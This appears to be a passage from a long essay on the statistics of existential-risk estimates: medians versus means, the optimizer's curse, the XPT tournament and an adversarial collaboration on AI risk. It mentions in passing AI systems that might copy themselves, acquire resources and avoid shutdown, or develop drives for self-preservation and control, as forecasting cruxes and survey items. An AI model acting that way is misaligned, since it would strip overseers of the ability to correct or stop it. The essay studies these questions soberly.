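The database's category for total risk shows why he included the first warning. Somebody made a copy of Aird's spreadsheet in or after May 2020 and converted eight of the entries to a chance per century, assuming a constant hazard:

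| Who | What the estimate covers | Number | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 17% | 17% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction before 2100 | 19% | 20.5% |
| William MacAskill, 2019 or 2020 | Existential catastrophe this century | 1% | 1.25% |
| John Leslie, 1996 | Extinction within five centuries | At least 30% | 6.9% |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation fails to survive the century | About 50% | 51% |
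| Metaculus users, 2019 | No living humans on 1 January 2100 | 1% | 1.25% |
| Willard Wells, 2009 | Extinction, per year | 0.3–0.4% | 29.6% |
| F. Simpson, 2016 | Global catastrophe, per year | 0.2% | 18.1% |

The copy gives a median of 17.57% and a mean of 18.20%. The eight estimates range from 1.25% to 51%, a spread hidden by two close averages given to two decimal places. The conversion corrects only the time window, so the estimates still refer to different outcomes. Rees was estimating the survival of civilisation, and Simpson's figure is for global catastrophe, which needn't be permanent. Without those two entries, the median drops to about 12%.

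Leslie, Wells and Simpson also draw on the same idea, the *doomsday argument*. In one version, people alive today are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all humans who will ever be born, so the total number of humans ever born will probably be at most 20 times the number born so far. Beard and colleagues rate the rigour of such arguments as very low. The copy has a quality column that gives the 2008 conference a weight of 10, Metaculus a 3 and every other entry in the table a 1, but neither average uses these weights.

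Suppose three people give 1%, 2% and 3% for extinction by 2100, and three others give 30%, 40% and 50% for an existential catastrophe at any time. The median of all six is 16.5%, halfway between 3% and 30%. It isn't a meaningful estimate for either question, and nobody gave an answer close to it. Reporting a separate median for each question, 2% and 40%, would be much more informative.

Anyone who wants a median must also turn each range into a single number. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that policymakers and journalists often do this by taking the middle or one end. One of their examples is a study that put the yearly chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia between 0.001% and 7%, with 90% confidence. The ordinary midpoint is 3.5%, and the geometric midpoint, which is the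 same factor away from both ends, is 0.08%. The choice of midpoint therefore changes the number used in the median 42-fold.

### Medians do not add up

Even if everyone answers the same questions, medians can mislead. Suppose a survey covers two risks that can't both happen, because either would end humanity. Three people answer:

| | First risk | Second risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | 20% | 21% |
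| Ben | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Chloe | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 11% |

The medians for the two risks add up to 4%, but the median total is 11%. Ada and Ben are each seriously worried about a different risk, so the median for each risk reflects neither worry. Means don't have this problem. Here they are 4.3% and 7.7%, which add up to 12%, the mean of the three totals.

The 2008 survey's 19% is the median of participants' separate answers about total risk, but readers could easily mistake it for the sum of the medians for single causes. A forum post, *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, describes the survey's various risks as giving 19% when "taken together". The medians for single causes add up to 17.6%, or 16.6% without nuclear wars, which "all wars" already includes. Subtracting 16.6% from 19% does not show that participants gave 2.4% to asteroids, climate change and everything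 else. Multiplying medians is just as unreliable, as Beard and colleagues point out, so the AGI panel's 80% and 50% gave only a rough figure for 2050.

### When the middle is empty

A median can also be unstable. If 50 people say 1% and 50 say 40%, the median is 20.5%, halfway between the two middle answers. One more answer of 1% would lower the median to 1%, while one more answer of 40% would raise it to 40%. The mean would move only from 20.5% to 20.3% or 20.7%.

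In larger surveys with many answers in between, one person seldom changes the median this much. But the median still doesn't show how far apart the answers are. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within the next five years. They range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, so the highest is ten billion times the lowest. No single number can represent such a group, and any median would stay the same if everyone above it doubled their estimate.

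Those upper answers may matter most to someone planning precautions. Beard and colleagues cite Alexey Turchin's argument that safety planners should prepare for the earliest date at which AGI could plausibly arrive rather than the median forecast, just as engineers design bridges to carry lorries heavier than the median.

### Who was asked, and who gave a number

The participants in 2008 had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and the respondents to the 2026 summit survey worked on such risks. Aird suspects that people who publish estimates are more pessimistic than average, because concern about the risks often led them to study the subject. Someone who finds the idea of such a catastrophe absurd rarely writes a paper putting its probability at 0.0001%. The median of these estimates therefore doesn't represent the opinion of scientists in general, though the pessimists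 may still be right, since they may have become concerned after examining good evidence.

Some experts won't give a number. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could happen. Manheim challenged them to give a basic reason why it was impossible, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. In the end only one still ruled it out, arguing that public health measures would always be enough. The experts were still unwilling to be quoted, because they thought that even discussing such events could damage their reputations. If they had only been sent a survey form, they would have answered zero or left it blank.

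Blank answers can change a median considerably. Sandberg and Bostrom left them out, and acknowledged that some might have meant zero. Suppose nine of 13 people answer a question with 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 30%, and four leave it blank. The median of the nine answers is 5%, but it falls to 2% if all four blanks are counted as zero.

Nonresponse is a larger problem. If the nine tenths who didn't answer AI Impacts' latest survey shared a reason, such as finding the questions silly, the median for all researchers could be very different from the published one.

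### Counting the same opinion several times

People pool estimates in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. Suppose 101 people independently judge whether a risk is above 5%, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, and the group's median will be on the majority's side of 5%. This works only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 2% of the time, and adding more people makes it less accurate. If everyone copies the same person, the group is no more accurate than that person.

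Between copying and independence, the loss depends on how strongly people's errors are correlated. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two people's errors, then $n$ people are worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, this is about two. Asking a thousand more would hardly help, because the result can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is exactly two. (The formula is for a mean, but shared errors limit a median in much the same way.)

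The 2008 survey has led people to count the same opinion more than once. The writer of *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* had settled on about 10%, or 5–19%, for this century, and listed four sources. They were the survey itself, the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, a Vox article and a report from 2016. But the Vox article cites the survey, and the 2016 report cites both the survey and the Stern Review, which leaves two sources. The Stern Review had assumed a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction for its economic model, and Aird left this out of his database because it wasn't meant as an estimate. So the main evidence behind the four sources was a questionnaire that about 13 people had filled in at a conference. (The writer couldn't work out where Vox's lower figure of 5% came from.)

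Anonymous online surveys help a little, but Beard and colleagues doubt that they make answers independent in such close-knit communities. Aird tried to reduce the problem by giving his readers a blank spreadsheet to record their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. He also hoped that showing many estimates would keep people from relying too heavily on one. CSER, the existential risk centre in Cambridge where the review began, recommends both collections but advises against combining estimates without carefully checking how they might interact.

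### Median, mean or odds?

Suppose those checks have gone well. Five people have answered the same question independently, with 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 40% and 90%. The median is 5% and the mean is 27%. A third option is the *geometric mean of odds*. It turns each probability $p_i$ into odds, multiplies them, takes the $n$th root and turns the result back into a probability:

$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

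The geometric mean of the five estimates' odds corresponds to a 7% probability of catastrophe. This method gives consistent results whether people estimate catastrophe or survival. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities instead gives 4.5% for catastrophe and 56% for survival, which don't add up to 100%.

One argument for the mean is that if we knew one of the five estimates was right but had no idea which, our own probability would be the average of all five, 27%. Means also add up correctly across separate risks. The objection is that the highest answers dominate the mean. The two most pessimistic people contribute 26 of the 27 percentage points, so the mean would barely change if the other three had all said one in a billion. High answers also explain how AI Impacts' 2023 survey could have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

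Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, has argued for the geometric mean of odds. One argument for it concerns new evidence. Suppose a finding is four times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and all five people accept this. By Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply their odds by four. The geometric mean of odds then rises from 7% to 24%, whether they change their estimates before or after pooling. With the mean, the order matters. If the five update first, their mean is 38%, but if we update their original mean of 27%, we get 60%. A group that pools by the mean could therefore report either number from the same opinions and the same evidence. (The median passes this test too, at least for an odd number of people.)

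Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a method based on averaging the logarithms of odds outperformed ordinary averages on questions about world events, where forecasts could be scored against what happened. Their method also pushes the pooled answer further towards 0% or 100%. This makes sense if the forecasters hold different evidence, since a person who had all of it would be more confident than any of them. It makes much less sense for people who have all read the same books about AI. The questions were also about ordinary politics, where forecasters rarely have to choose between 0.1% and 0.0001%.

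Those tiny numbers are the weak point of the geometric mean of odds. Changing one answer shows how each rule reacts:

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five answers | 5% | 27% | 7% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 5% | 27% | 2% |
| Highest answer rises from 90% to 99.9% | 5% | 29% | 17% |

The public's estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000 when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format. A method of combining estimates that depends heavily on whether someone wrote 0.1% or one in a million will therefore also depend on such accidents of wording. The median avoids this problem, and nobody can move it by exaggerating an answer that is already above or below it. But it also discards the difference when someone had good reasons for writing one in a million.

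Giving better judges more weight might avoid the choice, but it is hard to identify the better judges of existential risk. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer questions with known answers, and those who do well count for more. Beard and colleagues report that this has beaten simple averaging in several studies, but they don't think it suits existential risk, because nobody can test experts on questions of that kind. Other researchers have asked experts the same question twice, two years apart, to see whose answers were stable. That could penalise people who changed their answers because they had learned something.

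No rule is best on every test, so the choice should depend on the purpose. The median suits someone who wants to describe a typical respondent. Someone who treats the five answers as rival theories, one of them true, is better served by the mean. The geometric mean of odds works best for careful forecasters who mean their small probabilities literally. With answers as far apart as these five, the choice of rule changes the result more than fivefold, and a report that gives only one pooled figure hides that choice.

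### Picking the highest of many noisy estimates

Pooling combines several people's estimates of one risk, but a different error arises when people compare estimates of many risks and select the largest. titotal's *The best cause will disappoint you* credits Smith and Winkler with discovering this error, which they called the *optimizer's curse*. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* repeats their example of three options that are all worth zero. Each option's estimate has a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is about 0.85 too high on average, because selecting the highest estimate tends to select a large upward error.

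In a long post on the EA Forum in June 2026, titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied this to lists of threats to humanity. The simulation works as follows:

1. It creates 100 threats, each with a true probability of causing extinction. None is below 1 in 10 million, and each tenfold increase in danger makes a threat about ten times rarer.
2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. About two thirds of the estimates end up within a factor of 100 of the truth, in either direction.
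3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the truth.

Across thousands of repetitions, the median overestimate was about 60,000-fold. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of ending humanity, when its true chance was 0.00002%. The overestimate fell to around a thousandfold with only ten threats, and it was also smaller when the estimates were more accurate.

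The simulation also suggests a bias towards speculative threats. titotal gave half the threats errors of around a factor of 10 and the other half errors of around a factor of 100. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one, although the well-studied one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal concludes that a large gap between estimates isn't enough to show which threat is greater, not that Ord has the order wrong.

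The first reply, from dan.pandori, pointed out the main weakness, which is that the true risks in the simulation mostly lie within a factor of 100 of each other, while the errors cover about eight orders of magnitude. When the errors are so much larger than the real differences, the highest estimate is bound to be mostly error. titotal reran the simulation with more varied threats and smaller errors, making the most dangerous threat ten million times as dangerous as the least. The median overestimate was still over a hundredfold. Another participant, Clara Torres Latorre, pointed out that adding more threats wouldn't make the estimates reliable, because each new threat is another chance for a large error.

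Jack_S objected that the simulation excludes dangerous threats almost by definition, and the arithmetic supports this. With titotal's settings, each threat has a 1 in 100,000 chance of posing a risk of at least 1%, so only about one in a thousand simulated worlds, each with 100 threats, contains one that dangerous. Anyone who starts from that assumption will conclude that a 5% estimate is almost certainly a mistake, whatever the arguments behind it. And if the true risk were even 0.1%, no estimate could be more than a thousand times too high, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. The figure of 50,000 therefore depends on true risks being tiny, and the people making these estimates disagree about whether they are.

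The size of the correction depends on the same assumption. Working in powers of ten, let $m$ be the typical size of a threat, $s$ the spread of the true sizes, $e$ the spread of the errors and $x$ the estimate. If both spreads follow a bell curve, the best corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}\,(x - m)$$

Suppose a typical threat has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity, and someone estimates 5% for a particular one. If true risks vary by a factor of 10 and errors by a factor of 100, a Bayesian correction lowers the estimate 140-fold, to about 0.035%. If those two factors are swapped, it lowers the estimate less than fourfold, to about 1.4%. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that such corrections are often unrealistic, and they are here, because nobody has data on how true extinction risks vary.

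A median over many people should weaken the curse, as dan.pandori also noted, because independent errors partly cancel before anyone ranks the risks, but shared errors remain. If individual estimates are typically off by a factor of about 100 and half of the variance in their errors (measured in powers of ten) is common to everyone, even a median over a million people will typically be off by a factor of about 26. titotal thinks the errors about AI are largely shared, because early writers such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom shaped the communities that later produced the rankings. Jack_S answered that people such as Hinton, Bengio and various Chinese researchers came to worry about AI from other intellectual traditions, and that many people identified the risk before anyone ranked it. They disagree about the size of $\rho$ in the earlier formula, which neither side has measured.

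MaxReith observed that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best one to work on, even though that estimate is too high. A well-studied threat with a lower estimate may be the better choice only when some estimates are much noisier than others. Jack_S replied that a very uncertain threat can still be the most valuable one to research.

### What to publish with a median

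A median is most informative when everyone answered the same question, before seeing each other's answers, and when most answers lie fairly close to it. It then shows what a typical member of the group believes. For some purposes that is enough, even if the number is a poor guide to the actual risk. Rowe and Beard distinguish predicting a catastrophe from setting priorities and from coordinating people. Setting priorities may require only a ranking of the risks, and coordination may require only a limit that everyone can accept. If nearly everyone in a group thinks engineered pandemics are a greater risk than natural ones, a funder can use that ranking without trusting any of the percentages.

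Researchers who publish a median should also publish the exact question, how many people they invited, how many answered and how many left the question blank, so that others can judge the median. They should also report the quartiles and the share of answers below 0.1% and above 10%, which would show whether respondents split into two camps. If they want a total for several risks, they should ask for it separately, as Sandberg and Bostrom did.

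The best way to report a survey is to publish every answer without names. Sandberg and Bostrom did this in an appendix that shows each response as a grey dot, but people who repeat their 19% median rarely mention the dots. Answers of 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6% have the same median as answers of 0.1, 1, 5, 40 and 90%. Readers can't distinguish the two sets from the median alone, but with the individual answers they can see the difference and calculate whichever average suits their purpose.

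## How much disagreement remains when the question is the same

The XPT removed most of the mismatches that make published estimates hard to compare. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts received the same background material and gave probabilities for the same outcomes, causes and dates. Their disagreements therefore can't be due to differences in the questions.

The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then combined these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team could read another team's arguments. For dates up to 2030, the organisers could eventually check forecasts against what happened. For later dates they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other people will say.

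Hadshar gives the median probabilities of extinction from AI among the 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters who answered:

| By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The ratio falls partly because the groups disagree about timing. The experts' median for 2050 is more than a third of their median for 2100, while the superforecasters' is a twelfth. The 37-fold gap for 2050 is the product of a roughly eightfold disagreement about the risk by 2100 and a nearly fivefold disagreement about how much of that risk comes by 2050. In percentage points, though, the gap grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

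The 200-fold gap for 2030 will be almost impossible to settle. The experts' median estimate implies a 99.98% chance that humanity survives to the end of that year, and the superforecasters' median implies a 99.9999% chance. If humanity does survive, that will favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.0002.

The teams argued mainly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Others pointed to engineered diseases, attacks on supply chains and technologies that don't exist yet, and added that AI might need to succeed only once.

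The groups disagreed much less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. The one exception was a question about how to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on these risks. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share and AI the second largest.

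### The spread inside each group

Estimates within each group differ much more than the group medians do. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The philosopher David Thorstad, a sceptic about AI risk, put his p(doom) from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in 5 million. Commenters on LessWrong were incredulous, but that estimate would not have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the XPT's superforecasters.

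Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers for 2100 were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty. The highest of these answers was almost a thousand times the lowest, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight. Knowing only that someone is an AI expert therefore gives very little information about their estimate.

The tournament also included 15 experts on existential risk in general. They agreed more than any other group about 2100, with answers within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, but like the AI experts they disagreed widely about 2030. Short windows probably produce wider spreads because the probabilities are so small. Hardly anyone can intuitively tell one in 100,000 from one in a billion, while estimates for 2100 are often large enough that the 100% limit restricts how far apart they can be.

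These ranges describe only the people who took part. The organisers cautioned against treating the experts who signed up as representative of their fields.

### Why discussion changed so little

Few people changed their minds during the tournament, although some prizes rewarded persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side towards the other. They say this would be puzzling if the participants were methodical Bayesians.

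Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two Bayesians start with the same prior probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. Lasting disagreement therefore requires different priors, faulty reasoning or doubts about the other person's reasoning.

People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the probability of catastrophe because they started from different estimates. Suppose Nadia begins at 25% and Viktor at 0.1%, and both accept that a new finding is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, which takes Nadia to 77% and Viktor to about 1%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

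Karger and colleagues prefer a different explanation. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions because they would not soon be proved wrong. In support, they found that the strongest proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

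The first pattern is weak evidence, because an honest forecaster who expects AI to become dangerous in 2045 would also produce it. The second is stronger evidence, because people who still misjudge their opponents' beliefs after months of discussion have probably not absorbed all of their opponents' reasons, though they might also have spent most of their time among colleagues who share their worries.

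### Pairing the worried with the sceptical

Scott Alexander suggested another explanation for the lack of movement. He thought many participants had hardly encountered arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what psychologists call an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together on the question that divides them. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community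 recommended the 11 "concerned" participants, all of whom were experts. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their median estimates were:

| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 0.10% |
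| At the end | 20% | 0.12% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, which changed their forecast of how humanity would respond.

The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the roughly 170-fold gap at the end doesn't measure disagreement among experts or forecasters in general. It does show that dozens of hours of discussion can leave a large disagreement almost intact. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which counts against Alexander's explanation. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out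 the first point in that group's own summary, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Such stubbornness is common but not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scholars thought an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

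### Looking for evidence that would settle it

The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates. Most would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7 to about 21.5. So one of the strongest explanations the project could test by 2030 accounts for about 5% of the disagreement. The participants examined many other questions, but the answers are probably correlated, and nobody knows how much they would narrow the gap in total.

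Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris helps to explain why the figure is so low. The sceptics gave such a finding roughly a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%. For their beliefs to be consistent, they must lower the estimate to about 0.09% if no such finding appears:

$$0.01 \times 1\% + 0.99 \times 0.09\% \approx 0.1\%$$

So they would react strongly to a result they didn't expect, and barely at all to the one they did.

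Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Bayesians can't expect evidence to push their own estimate in a particular direction, so a concerned person at 25% must expect her later estimate to be 25% on average. She and her opponent can each expect the gap between them to close only if they think the evidence will surprise the other. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if a single question could settle most of a disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

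The groups also wanted to learn different things. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about progress in aligning AI, and one was about whether great powers would go to war by 2030. The sceptics' best questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups thought they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This might be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence.

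### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, AI causing the human population to fall by half, and human well-being dropping below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median probability for at least one of these happening was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

The question changed in both its time span and the outcomes it covered, so the answers do not show that the groups disagree only about the date. If the risk were the same every year, the sceptics' 30% would imply a 2.7% chance of such an outcome by 2100. Their estimate of existential catastrophe by then was 0.12%, more than 20 times lower. The rest of the difference must come from the milder outcomes, or from risk that the sceptics expect to grow after 2100. Asking about extinction alone over a thousand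 years would separate these explanations.

Timing clearly matters, though perhaps not the date when capable AI arrives. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Some sceptics thought that causing serious harm would also require strong physical abilities, or that many tasks would still need people.

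Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did.

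Readers of the study disagreed about this last difference. One thought the concerned side needed a long argument, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is good reason to make them, and that this one's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a strong sign that it is wrong too. That reply has some force, but it depends on skill with familiar questions carrying over to this one.

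### What do AI experts disagree about?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement instead of asking for probabilities. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, mostly authors from a leading conference. The 111 who responded rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale.

The answers formed two clusters. In one, people tended to think that future AI will be a tool without goals of its own, that humans can always turn it off, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. In the other, people expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, and 43% thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated,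 so some evidently consider the two views compatible.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises. He measured familiarity by whether people knew terms such as *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

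However, the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The cause might also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than the rest, so they may account for much of the correlation. Field also gave people short passages to read, some warning about AI, and found no clear effect on their opinions. The reading took only a few minutes, but participants in the adversarial collaboration had weeks, and the result was similar.

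The answers also correlated with when, if ever, people wanted AGI. Those who thought nobody should ever build it mostly rejected the claim that we can always turn AI off, giving it an average rating of 1.8 out of 5. Those who wanted AGI soon gave it an average of 3.4. People's beliefs about whether AI can be turned off may determine how soon they want AGI, or they may adopt the belief that suits what they already want. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

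### Whose estimates deserve more weight?

Accuracy so far does not settle the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on them.

They made different mistakes. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so more:

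| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four pieces of evidence all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they might favour the experts by as little as 2 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

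Correcting the superforecasters' AI timelines would not remove much of their disagreement with the experts, though their underestimates of AI progress are a reason to distrust those timelines. Among people who took the survey after the XPT, the experts' median probability of AI extinction by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' estimate was still six times as high.

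The institute also tested whether accurate forecasters give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Among the experts it found no meaningful relationship, and the most worried experts made much the same short-range forecasts as the most sceptical. In the tournament as a whole, all correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were close to zero. The two could still be related, because scores on 38 questions depend partly on luck, which makes real correlations look weaker. If half the variation in scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.2.

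Among the public, people who did better on the short-range questions tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. One explanation is that better forecasters see less danger. Another is that some people answered carelessly, so they did badly on the short-range questions and wrote 5% or 10% for extinction because it looked like a small number. The second explanation is plausible because the public's estimate of extinction fell sharply when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. It would also explain why experts and superforecasters, few of whom would answer so carelessly, don't show the same pattern.

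Individual forecasters in the XPT also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were easy to get right with these rules because they concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts no change would also give extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast would look correct until extinction happened.

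### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring tries to provide the feedback that outcomes can't. In the XPT it worked roughly like this:

1. Each forecaster gave their own probability for a question, such as extinction from AI by 2100.
2. They also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say.
3. The organisers compared these predictions with the actual answers.
4. The forecasters whose predictions came closest received the highest scores.

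Suppose Petra predicts that the experts' median will be 4% and the superforecasters' 0.5%, while Milan predicts 15% and 10%. The actual medians were 3% and 0.38%, so Petra scores better. Her score doesn't depend on her own opinion about extinction or on what happens by 2100.

The method is meant to encourage careful thought about the real question. If the people Petra has to predict are well informed and trying to be right, working out the right answer is a good way for her to guess theirs. If they reason the same way about her, each side has reason to give the answer it believes is correct.

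Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, so they can converge on any number, accurate or not. If everyone expects everyone else to say 5%, then 5% is the best prediction, even for someone with private evidence that the risk is 40%. The method can therefore show who understands the opinions of others, but it can't detect an error that everybody shares.

In the XPT, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a difference of less than a factor of three. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people, so a single changed answer could have moved their median a lot.

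Hadshar mentions some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate on short-range questions. If that extended to the year 2100, the lower estimates would deserve more weight, but nobody knows whether it does. The superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. They had a social advantage in predicting each other, because they belong to a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

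People may also assume that others think as they do, which would give high scores to anyone with a typical view. That can't be the whole explanation, because the top-scoring superforecasters' median was only about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. They apparently knew that others were more worried than they were.

None of these checks shows that one group's estimates should replace everyone else's. The experts have a better record on AI progress and the superforecasters have a longer record on other subjects, but neither record includes anything like extinction.

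### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that this uncertainty disqualifies the estimates from informing policy. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that they could accept without already sharing its beliefs.
2. A probability can supply such a reason only if it rests on comparable past events, on a well-established theory, or on the judgment of people who have shown skill at this kind of forecast.
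3. Extinction from AI has no adequate reference class.
4. No established theory gives its probability.
5. Nobody can show skill at forecasting it.
6. So governments should not base such policies on these probabilities.

The adversarial collaboration supports the third premise. The sceptics used slow historical change as their reference class, while the concerned participants used species displaced by humans. In eight weeks of discussion, neither side found a reason to adopt the other's. The accuracy results support the fifth premise, since accuracy on the resolved questions wasn't associated with higher or lower estimates of extinction.

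The second premise is easier to doubt. Beard and colleagues point out that people can examine an argument without knowing its author's track record. Karger accepted part of the criticism in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, saying that it is very hard for policymakers to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who explain the important mechanisms. If so, the XPT teams' written reasons may be more useful to a government than their medians.

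The first premise covers only policies that restrict freedom. A government can fund safety research or require companies to report accidents without limiting anyone much. The demand for reasons also applies to developers, because people who may be harmed by a technology can ask them to justify the risk.

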